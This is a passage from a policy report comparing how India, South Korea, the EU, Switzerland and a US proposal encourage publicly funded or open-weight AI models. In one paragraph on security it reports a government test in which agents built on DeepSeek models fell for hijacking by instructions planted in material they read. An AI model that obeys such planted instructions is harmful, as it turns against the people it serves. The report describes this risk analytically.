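It is less clear who paid the other 60%. PIB describes the whole sum as government support, and Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* cites a report that developers of foundation models pay nothing for computing. In another note, PIB says the government funds up to 25% of the cost through grants and equity. The government may have paid the rest of Sarvam's bill in return for a claim on its shares, which would reconcile most of these accounts, but the contracts are not public.

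Sarvam did give the government such a claim. According to The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, the company issued debentures (a form of loan) that must later convert into shares. The newspaper expected them to become a 1–2% stake in Sarvam, which investors valued at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than the $11 million subsidy. In July 2026, Raj's *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* still described the stake as a proposal.

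If the government receives the shares, taxpayers may recover their money whether or not Sarvam publishes anything. But a government that owns shares in a developer also gains when the developer keeps a valuable model to itself. India should decide whether it wants financial return or openness more before it signs the next agreement.

### Whether Sarvam had to publish

When the government chose Sarvam, journalists did not expect the company to open its model, according to Drishti IAS's *Sarvam to Build India's First Indigenous AI Model*. Critics, including Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, objected that Sarvam would keep a model that taxpayers had helped to fund, even though DeepSeek had given away one it built with private money. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the government was getting equity in return for its computing power, and promised applications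 in the public interest and lower running costs.

In July 2025 his co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, announced that Sarvam would publish the models after all. Singh confirmed that the government-sponsored models would be publicly available.

This was probably a later choice and not a contractual duty. The published terms did not require it, and if the contract had, Kumar could have said so when people complained. But a trade report from May, *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* (2025), already called Sarvam's planned model "open source", which is some evidence of a duty. Officials and journalists use that phrase loosely, but Sarvam's funding agreement could contain an unpublished clause requiring openness.

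If Sarvam acted by choice, it conceded more in response to public criticism than it had under the government's terms. Sarvam was unusually exposed to such criticism because it presents itself as India's national AI company and sells to Indian public bodies. A government could not expect criticism to have the same effect on a foreign developer with few Indian customers.

### What Sarvam published, and who uses it

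Sarvam presented two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, at the New Delhi summit on 18 February 2026 and released the weights on 6 March. The Indian Express' *Sarvam releases open-weight models debuted at AI Summit* (2026) reports that both are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They are available from Hugging Face and from AIKosh, the Indian government's repository, so an Indian hospital can get them without relying on a foreign website.

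In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model is about as capable overall as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone could already download, so releasing it probably added little to what attackers could do. Sarvam also designed its own method of splitting text into tokens for 22 Indian languages. It reports needing fewer tokens per word than other open models, which could save public services money.

Government bodies have begun to use Sarvam's technology, but this is weak evidence for the value of publishing model weights. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, arranged for Sarvam to build voice services and fraud alerts on the agency's own computers. NVIDIA's *Global Public Sector* says the agency now uses them, though NVIDIA supplies the chips. An agency can get such a system through a private contract without anyone else receiving the weights.

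BHASHINI, the government's translation and speech platform, is a better example. It offers models that Sarvam has opened, according to *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models*. The platform serves more than 500 government websites and handles over 15 million requests a day, but those figures cover about 350 models. They do not measure how many people use Sarvam's models, or whether farmers and patients get better answers because of them.

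The Mission has since extended its support to 20 model proposals. In July 2026 the IT minister told Parliament that developers had publicly released five of them, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. The other 15 may be unfinished, but without a published deadline Parliament cannot tell a late model from one its developer has decided not to release.

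### South Korea's tournament

In June 2025, South Korea's government announced a competition to develop Korean foundation models, and 15 groups of companies and universities applied. The science ministry planned to judge them on openness and their effect on other Korean companies as well as on performance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. The science minister told parliament that start-ups, small companies and academics should be able to use the results.

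In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It gave them credit for proposing open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially (The Asia Business Daily). Three teams could borrow either 1,024 H100 chips or 512 of the newer B200s. SK Telecom and Naver got none at first because they were renting chips to the government for the project. The ministry also bought training data for all five, including broadcast video worth 20 billion won.

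The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained. In the first evaluation, benchmarks counted for 40% of the score, expert review for 35% and user testing for 25%, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). NC AI finished last and left the project.

The government also disqualified Naver, which had used encoders from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Encoders are smaller networks that turn images and sound into numbers for the main language model to process. Naver argued that the encoders were separate from its language model and that it could replace them at any time. The rules on foreign components were unclear when the teams submitted their models. The government decided afterwards that teams could use foreign designs but had to train every component's weights themselves.

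This did not settle what "independent" meant. All five teams had drawn on foreign designs to some degree. A ministry official said in late January 2026 that teams could use foreign open models if they proved they could develop their own (The Asia Business Daily's *The National AI Team Trapped by the Independence Dilemma*).

The disqualification shows that independence and openness are separate aims. The government wanted Korean companies to share their models, but it penalised Naver for using one that a Chinese company had shared. The penalty makes sense if the purpose is to train Korean engineers to build every part. A hospital using the model would care more whether the licence lets it keep running the component. A downloaded Qwen encoder would still work even if Alibaba closed its later models.

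The government then held an extra competition to replace Naver and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people. All four remaining teams opened their newest models in July 2026. Motif's was the strongest on benchmarks, and Kan and colleagues considered it the best open model from outside China at the time. They estimate that its computing cost only about $15 million.

On 18 August the government eliminated Motif, which had come last in both the expert review and the user testing. The users knew which company had made each model, so they may have favoured famous names. The experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Kan and colleagues also heard that the experts feared foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad, and find this fear puzzling because the competition requires teams to open all their technical components. But publishing a model does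 not transfer the skill of the people who built it, and a foreign owner could keep Motif's next model closed.

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still in the competition, and the government plans to choose the two winners at the end of 2026.

It is unclear how much openness the project added. SK Telecom had already published a smaller model before the ministry chose its team, so it might have opened its newest one anyway. Kan and colleagues describe all four July models as open source, but companies also use that label for models with restrictive licences. In its account of the teams' plans, the ministry promises only that other companies may use the models commercially, so a Korean hospital would have to read each licence before relying on a model. There is also no evidence yet that the project has helped patients or pupils in South Korea, and the tournament's tests were not designed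 to measure this.

### A right to use or publication to all

| | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What the published terms or plans offered | A perpetual licence for the government | Models that other companies could use commercially |
| Role of openness in selection | Not a listed criterion | Earned credit |
| Continuing leverage | Payments at milestones | An evaluation about every six months |
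| Models released by July 2026 | 5 of 20 supported | All 4 in that round |

A licence to the state is enough when only public bodies need the model, and it should cost the taxpayer less than publication. Publishing the model also makes it available to private clinics, universities and companies that might build tools for farmers. In a country where many people rely on private doctors or charities, a licence for "public use" could lose much of the intended benefit.

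Giving credit for openness is weaker than requiring it, because a team can make up the points elsewhere. Suppose openness were worth 5 of the 100 points in South Korea's scoring. A team with a closed model could make up the difference by averaging 12.5 points higher on the benchmarks, which count for 40%. Teams also receive the credit for a plan, which they may change after winning. Kan and colleagues report that opening the components had become a requirement by the 2026 rounds. That requirement is safer if it is written into the contracts.

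The two designs also protect users differently if a company later closes its models. Anyone who has downloaded Sarvam's weights can keep using them under the Apache licence, although Sarvam may stop correcting faults. The government's perpetual licence would be less useful by itself. If Sarvam shut down its service and the state had never received the weights, public hospitals could not run the model even though they had the right to use it.

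Neither design clearly covers the next model. In July 2026 Das, in *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms*, reported that Sarvam planned a model with a trillion weights within six months. That model could build on experience that Indian taxpayers helped pay for, but Sarvam's 2025 promise concerned the models it was then developing with the Mission's support. South Korea keeps some leverage over its remaining teams because they want to pass the next evaluation. It has no such leverage over Motif, which now gets no support and may have to move abroad to raise money. Koreans can still use the model that Motif published in July.

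Companies that receive public money may also change their business. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan (November 2026), describes a dispute over Sarvam's plan to host other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. They think a company that takes public support should remain accountable for the abilities it was supposed to develop. This is fair, but a government that wants to enforce that duty should write it into the contract.

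### What a sound clause would specify

A vague duty to "open" a model would let a developer publish a weaker version and keep the better one private. The clause should therefore specify which models it covers, such as every model trained with the subsidised chips, and list what the developer must release. *Advancing Open Source AI in India* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recommends that publicly funded AI projects release at least their source code, weights, evaluation data and adequate documentation. It also recommends that India give open projects priority when allocating computing power. The IndiaAI Mission co-published the paper more than a year after issuing its own, much looser terms.

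Indian officials have shown that they can list the parts of an AI system precisely. The terms of an Indian Navy project that uses the Mission's chips cover the source code, training data, training pipelines and weights, and make all of them the Navy's exclusive property (iDEX). A health ministry could use a similar list to set out what a developer must publish, leaving out any training data that contains patients' records. It should also require the developer to list components from other companies and their licences. This would avoid a dispute like Naver's and tell users what they may do with the whole system.

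The clause should also name the licence. A clause that only requires commercial use to be allowed could still permit a revenue threshold like Moonshot's, which might stop a local cloud company from hosting the model for small clinics. Apache 2.0 avoids this problem. A government may accept a narrower licence in return for a smaller subsidy, but it should understand the restrictions before it agrees.

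A publication deadline works best if it runs from an event the developer cannot easily postpone. Sarvam released its weights 16 days after presenting the models, but if the deadline ran from the launch, another developer could delay publication by putting off the launch. The contract could instead require publication within, say, 90 days of the end of the subsidised computing. It should also specify whether the duty covers corrections and later versions, and for how long. Publishing safety corrections for two years would add little work, but having to publish every future model would discourage good applicants.

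A safety exception is necessary, but a broad one would let the developer avoid the duty whenever publication became inconvenient. The exception should depend on independent tests of what an attacker could do with a modified model. India's AI Safety Institute, announced on the same day as the call for proposals, could run these tests. If a model failed, the government would get a copy under a confidential licence, and the institute could compare the model with other open models again every six months as they improved.

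The remedy for a breach needs the most care. If Sarvam had broken a duty to publish and the only penalty had been repaying its subsidy, it would have owed about $11 million, less than 1% of what investors thought the company was worth. A successful company could choose to repay the money and close its model. It would be better to require the developer, before it receives the last instalment, to deposit the weights with the ministry or an independent custodian and give permission to publish them on the agreed date. The government could then release the model through AIKosh even if the developer had changed its mind, moved abroad or gone bankrupt.

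## Europe: lighter duties for open models, and models built with public money

India and South Korea could bind only the developers who applied for their computing power. Two methods used in Europe put even less pressure on companies. The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes fewer duties on developers who publish certain models under an open licence. Switzerland, which is not in the EU, paid for its own model and published it.

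### What the AI Act lifts and what it keeps

The lighter duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model qualifies as general-purpose: its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

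| Duty | Closed model, or open model whose licence doesn't qualify | Open model that qualifies | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for developers outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
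| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act does not require anyone to open a model. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page contains no duty to publish weights, and it requires authorities to keep the documents they receive confidential, including any trade secrets. The Commission can ask for access to a model to evaluate it, but that does not allow a hospital, for example, to run the model. EU competition law is a separate route to compulsory access.

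The Commission justifies the relief on the grounds that open models can help research and the economy, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the model's internal design and information on its use has already been fairly transparent. The last two general duties still apply because published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

In practice the relief is small. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, which is much of what it would otherwise have to give to companies that build on the model. The developer mainly avoids the paperwork for authorities and the cost of a representative. *Open Source and AI*, an account of the Act by the French consultancy inno3, calls the relief "largely formal", which seems fair.

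A separate rule helps hospitals and schools that adapt a model. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means roughly another 5 trillion, far more than any hospital would attempt. But the finished tool may still count as high-risk, whatever the model's licence.

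The Act does nothing to encourage the release of specialised models. The guidelines give weather models as an example of models that are not general-purpose, so the developers of the models behind India's monsoon forecasts would have no duties under these rules that open release could reduce.

### Which licences qualify

Under the guidelines, anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The licence may require users to credit the developer or share their changes on similar terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. It cannot limit use to research, require extra permission above a certain number of users, or demand a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

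Meta's small Muse Glimmer model uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which meets these conditions. According to press reports, the licence for the larger Muse Spark Open requires companies above a revenue threshold to get Meta's agreement to sell access to the model, so it would not meet them.

The Commission is stricter about commercial terms than about data. A developer can qualify without releasing its training data, or even enough information for others to build an equivalent model. A model can therefore count as open source under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

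### Why the exemption ends for the strongest models

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk means a risk from the most advanced models that could affect the whole EU market. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as carrying this risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and may argue that the model is not among the most capable.

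The guidelines say that an open licence is not enough to excuse such a model. The exemption exists because publication can replace some paperwork about a model, but publication does not make the model less dangerous. Testing before release matters most, because publication makes some of the other remaining duties harder to fulfil. A developer cannot see every serious incident that involves a downloaded copy, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

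The threshold measures effort more than ability. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token. The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion weights, and its builders first trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the threshold. The July 2026 update added 2 trillion tokens, which brings the total training compute to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A model of this size would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Apertus could then lose its exemption, even if other models were still far stronger, unless its builders persuaded the Commission that it did not belong in that class.

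### Whether the exemption has changed anyone's choice

The licences of 2026 suggest that the exemption matters little to large companies. Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta all attached commercial thresholds to strong models that year, although the Commission had already said that such terms would disqualify a model from the exemption. They probably valued the income or the protection from rivals more than the reduced paperwork. Or they may have expected their models to be classed as posing systemic risk anyway, so that a freer licence would have gained them nothing under the Act.

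The exemption could matter more to universities and small companies, which have fewer lawyers. But many of them publish models for other reasons and would do so without the exemption, so their releases are not evidence that the incentive works.

The effect of a duty that the Act keeps is easier to see. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) say in *Apertus* that they filtered their training data to comply with the Act's data rules. They left out material from websites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away, and applied the owners' January 2025 preferences to older copies of those sites too.

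The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the open-source exemption in Article 53. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses, including those in education, to December 2027, and the rules for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2028 (Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026)).

One amendment could still affect publishers of image models. From December 2026, it will forbid placing an AI system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it from generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Users can often remove such measures from a downloaded model, so publishers will need to know what counts as "reasonable".

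The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The lighter duties for open models may become more valuable to developers if the Commission starts issuing fines.

### What Switzerland built

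Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it on 2 September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In their launch announcement, *Apertus* (2025), the three institutions presented it as a basis for chatbots, translation systems and educational tools.

The builders published the weights, copies from earlier stages of training, the training code, the tests and the scripts for preparing the data, all under permissive licences. This goes well beyond what the AI Act requires. The OSAI Index, which checks how open models are, also lists the data and code as available. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation of the latest model's public training summary, scored it 100 for completeness but 70 for correctness.

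Training used up to 4,096 GPUs on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, the original training of the larger model takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $13 million at a rental price of $3 an hour. The speed and the price are assumptions, and this rough estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the smaller model.

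Switzerland already had the supercomputer, so the cost was partly the other research that could have used it. Apertus takes up a significant share of the public computing available, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that people disagree about this, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English. The builders count more than 1,800 languages in the training data, but the model does not speak all of them well. Their later training for conversation covered 149 languages, and some of their tests covered 94. A health ministry that needs one of the others should test the model in that language before relying on it.

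The update, Apertus 1.5, added support for images and audio and improved the model's reasoning. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released it in July under Apache 2.0, alongside a recently introduced set of 16 smaller models for modest hardware. They plan to release version 2.0 in 2027.

### How Apertus performs

Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported in 2025 that Apertus led the fully open models on multilingual tests and beat some open-weight models. But Ibrahim reports that on the builders' own benchmarks, the original 70-billion-weight model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works extensively with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

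EuroLLM is a useful comparison because it had EU research funding. Its developers trained it on MareNostrum 5, a Barcelona supercomputer part-funded by the EU, and concentrated on Europe's languages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they report a score of 69.8 for their 22-billion-weight model and 67.9 for the much larger first Apertus. EuroLLM scores about the same and, being smaller, is cheaper to run, but it can handle only half as much text at once.

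Some Apertus users blame the performance gap on openness, because a developer that publishes its data and respects copyright has less to train on, and they may be partly right. But OLMo 3.1, a fully open American model with 32 billion weights, scored 80.1 in the same comparison, so publishing everything does not by itself prevent a better result.

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. On 20 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna won six, Apertus 1.5 won two and they tied on 12 (Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*). If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the test is too small to show which is better. The first version of Apertus had lost nine to three against an older OpenAI model.

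The agency still considers Apertus weaker on faithfulness, meaning how far the sources support every part of an answer. For a public information service, faithfulness matters more than a mathematics score. In one case the software around the model was partly at fault because it had retrieved an outdated population figure for Zurich. By September 2026 Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

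### Who uses it

People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions. AI Singapore used Apertus for one version of its models for Southeast Asian languages because researchers there wanted to know exactly what data had gone into it.

The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents. The service lets its migration office translate personal papers in several languages without sending them to a commercial provider. The Basel news site Bajour runs the model locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one basis for MeditronFO, a framework for building open medical models.

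Switzerland got a model it can keep using and improving, and it did not need power over any company to get it. The evidence that the public has benefited is much weaker. Ticino would need to show that its translations are now faster or more accurate, and MeditronFO has not yet been shown to improve patients' outcomes.

### Public AI and digital public goods

Apertus is an example of public AI, a term for AI that public institutions pay for, control and keep available, much as they do with libraries. Publishing the weights is only part of this, because a school without suitable computers also needs someone to run the model. The Swiss supercomputing centre now offers academics an API for Apertus. Outside Switzerland, the organisation Public AI offers a chat service and a platform for developers (Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*). Users of these services still have to send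 their data to an outside operator.

A digital public good is a narrower idea. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software, data, standards and content that protect users and help with the UN's development goals. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how the alliance's standard should treat AI. The United Nations University report, produced with funding from the Asian Development Bank, draws on interviews and a survey of 37 people. As of June 2026, when the report came out, the alliance had not recognised any AI system under its standard.

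An open licence does not give a poor country the data, computers and staff it needs to use a model. The standard also expects both openness and safety, but officials from the bank warn in a foreword that publishing every component could invite misuse. Stinckwich and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree, which suits a certificate better than the AI Act's yes-or-no test does. However, a developer deciding what it must file needs a clear answer.

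Their most useful recommendation is to tie funding and purchasing to regular reports on results as well as to the original certificate. A ministry could learn from a certificate that it may copy a medical chatbot, but not whether the chatbot helps patients.

### Whether a public model needs to match the best

Critics can object that public models are too weak to be worth the money. The usual reply is that many public services do not need the best model, which is true for some tasks. Ticino needs good translations and confidentiality, and its migration office would gain little from a model that can solve research problems in mathematics. Apertus did at least as well as the OpenAI model on 14 of Liip's 20 questions. The reply is weaker for a medical tool or a benefits adviser, where a less faithful model could give people wrong answers about their treatment or rights.

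The reply also leaves out the closest competitor, the open-weight models that companies release for free. A service that does not need the best closed model can download one of these instead. Most estimates put them less than a year behind the best closed models, so if Magnolfi is right, the first Apertus was probably more than a year behind the companies' open models too. Running Alibaba's Qwen on Ticino's own computers would keep migrants' papers just as private.

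A public model therefore has to offer something that companies' free models lack. Apertus offers known training data, attention to small languages such as Romansh, and a team that has no commercial reason to stop publishing. The last point matters more now that Alibaba has closed its latest flagship model. If more companies do the same, governments will need people who know how to build models.

That is a reason to keep a capable team, but not to spend all the available money on larger training runs. Some of it would be better spent on test sets like Rwanda's health questions, which would remain useful as Apertus and its rivals change.

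## The United States: a proposed antitrust exemption in return for open models

Private companies own the strongest American models, so the US government can't publish them the way Switzerland published Apertus, which it had built itself. In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposed a way to open some models without buying them. Congress would exempt AI laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, and in return those laboratories would have to publish the weights of capable models.

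### Why laboratories want protection

Antitrust law exists to keep companies competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others by weighing their harms against their benefits.

A laboratory's antitrust risk depends on how it wants to cooperate with its rivals. If OpenAI warned Anthropic about fake accounts that were copying its models' answers, an antitrust case would be unlikely. An agreement to delay dangerous models is harder to defend. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, such an agreement can look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing exemptions for joint research protect it only partly.

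Joint testing falls in between. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Lawfare suggests they may have feared attention from regulators. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, but companies were still waiting for one after the comment period closed in May (AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*).

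Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to stop this uncertainty from deterring legitimate security work. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and asked for an antitrust waiver that would let leading laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

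### The bargain

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would attach a price to that protection:

1. A laboratory claims the exemption, which lets it work with rivals on safety and against theft and distillation (training a model on another's outputs).
2. It commits to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators assess the risk of each model before its release.
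4. If the model passes, the laboratory publishes the weights.

A model that fails the evaluation therefore stays closed. The institute's summary of the plan does not set release dates, name the evaluators, or specify what a laboratory must do if its model fails.

The institute wants American models to replace Chinese ones. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese models handled more than 45% of the weekly volume by April. The institute calls Chinese models the "global default" for open-weight AI, but their lead in downloads was only 4.5 percentage points. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably care more about price than, for example, a hospital does.

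The institute's security evidence is more relevant to public services. In an American government test in 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to fall for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. A hospital assistant that opens outside email would face this risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as any of the DeepSeek models, so publishing the weights does not cause the weakness. The institute suggests that China may have chosen weak safeguards deliberately, but developers with little time or money for safety work could produce the same result. The institute also acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state planted a backdoor.

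### Whether the released models would be good enough

A released model would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to expose the developer's valuable techniques. The institute believes that some models can meet all three conditions, but admits that the range of such models is narrow.

British testers found that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the same gap held for every ability, an American laboratory that published its best model three months after launch would be one to four months ahead of the Chinese open models. After six months it would be somewhere between one month ahead and two months behind, and after a year it would be at least five months behind. By this rough calculation, the laboratory would have to publish within about half a year to have the stronger model, when the release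 would also add most to what attackers can do.

A laboratory could publish a smaller model instead. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models, though its purpose is to let outsiders study safety without access to the full-sized ones. The paper cites research in which safety methods developed on small models also worked on large ones. But a model that is useful to researchers may still be too weak to replace Alibaba's Qwen in a company's software.

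Users also care about more than how capable a model is. The institute thinks Chinese models attract users largely because they are cheaper, and developers hesitate to build on American open models because they don't know when the next one will be released. A slightly weaker American model released every spring might well attract users.

The institute expects cloud companies to compete to host the released models and so push prices down. This competition would be weaker if a laboratory could meet its duty with a licence as restrictive as the one for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Among recent releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

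### What a laboratory would gain by refusing

A laboratory that declined the bargain could keep its weights closed and would remain subject to current antitrust law. Antitrust officials think this law forbids less than the laboratories fear.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any leading laboratory with a concern. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

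The two agencies also told companies in 2014 that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. If the guidance covers joint testing and distillation, laboratories will get most of what they need without publishing anything, and they will have little reason to accept the institute's bargain.

The exemption would be worth more if it covered agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which the 2014 statement does not clearly address. But those agreements could also harm customers the most, since they might wait longer and pay more. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether such coordination needed special protection.

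A laboratory would also lose sales by publishing its model. In the earlier illustrative example for Meta's industry, a developer's closed model earns $40 million a month until open rivals catch up after six months, and $20 million a month afterwards. If cooperation against distillation delayed the rivals, the developer would earn an extra $20 million for each month of delay. But if it had to publish the model after six months, its income would fall to $8 million a month whether or not the rivals had caught up, so it would gain nothing from delaying them further.

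Suppose it could instead publish a smaller model that reduced the main model's income by $5 million a month for the remaining 18 months. The total cost would be $90 million, and the exemption would pay for itself if it held rivals back by four and a half months. These figures are invented, but a company would have a real reason to publish a model well below its best.

A company's decision to join would also depend on what its competitors did. If OpenAI and Google joined and Anthropic stayed out, Anthropic would miss their warnings about attacks. Large customers might also start to insist on security standards that the group had written. But Anthropic could keep selling its closed models while its rivals gave some of theirs away. If most of the industry joined, the disadvantages of staying out could outweigh that benefit, and the duty to open models would become hard to refuse. Congress could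 reduce the pressure to join by requiring members to share urgent security warnings with everyone.

Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced a separate House bill to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models (U.S. House of Representatives). The bill would make it easier for laboratories to refuse the antitrust exemption, because they could benefit from the bill's protection without opening their models.

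The public benefit would vary by company. Meta already publishes some of its models, so an exemption might reward it for releases it would have made anyway. Congress has more to gain from a bargain with Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, and it has some leverage because Anthropic's chief executive has asked for an exemption.

### Who would judge whether a model is safe

Under this bargain, a laboratory that would rather keep its weights private might want its model to fail the safety test, whereas a company selling a product normally wants it to pass. The laboratory could submit a model with poor safeguards or encourage the evaluators to be strict. Laboratories should therefore neither choose the evaluators nor pay them directly.

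The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that helped to test Kimi K3, is an obvious candidate. Two proposed bills offer alternatives. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have independent verification organisations review the companies that train the most capable systems (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A draft bill from Anthropic would put independent evaluators, whose salaries the laboratories might pay, under the Commerce Department, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

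Anthropic's draft would let the government halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. That threshold might be reasonable for shutting down a service people already rely on, but it would be far too high for deciding whether to publish weights, because nobody can recall them if the risk appears later. Evaluators should instead compare a modified version of the model with the Chinese models anyone can already download.

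Congress would also have to decide what happens to a laboratory's exemption when its model fails the evaluation. A laboratory that kept the exemption regardless could avoid publication by failing every time, but evaluators would be under pressure to pass dangerous models if a failure ended the exemption immediately. Congress could give the laboratory a limited period, such as six months, to correct the model or publish a weaker one that passes before it loses the exemption.

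### The argument in Washington

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models but let developers decide whether to release them. The plan's wider aim was "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in The American Spectator's *American Dominance in AI Starts With Open-Weight Models*.

A year later, many companies feared that Washington was about to restrict open models. Kimi K3 had just appeared, and the White House accused its developer of copying an American model. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter that asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral (ComplexDiscovery). According to Willison's *Open letters about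 AI development* (2026), Microsoft coordinated the letter. OpenAI joined within days, and the list grew to more than 270 companies in two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*.

Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. The signatories argue that defenders nevertheless need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be breached. Many signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia, for instance, sells to more customers if thousands of organisations run their own models than if a few laboratories serve everyone.

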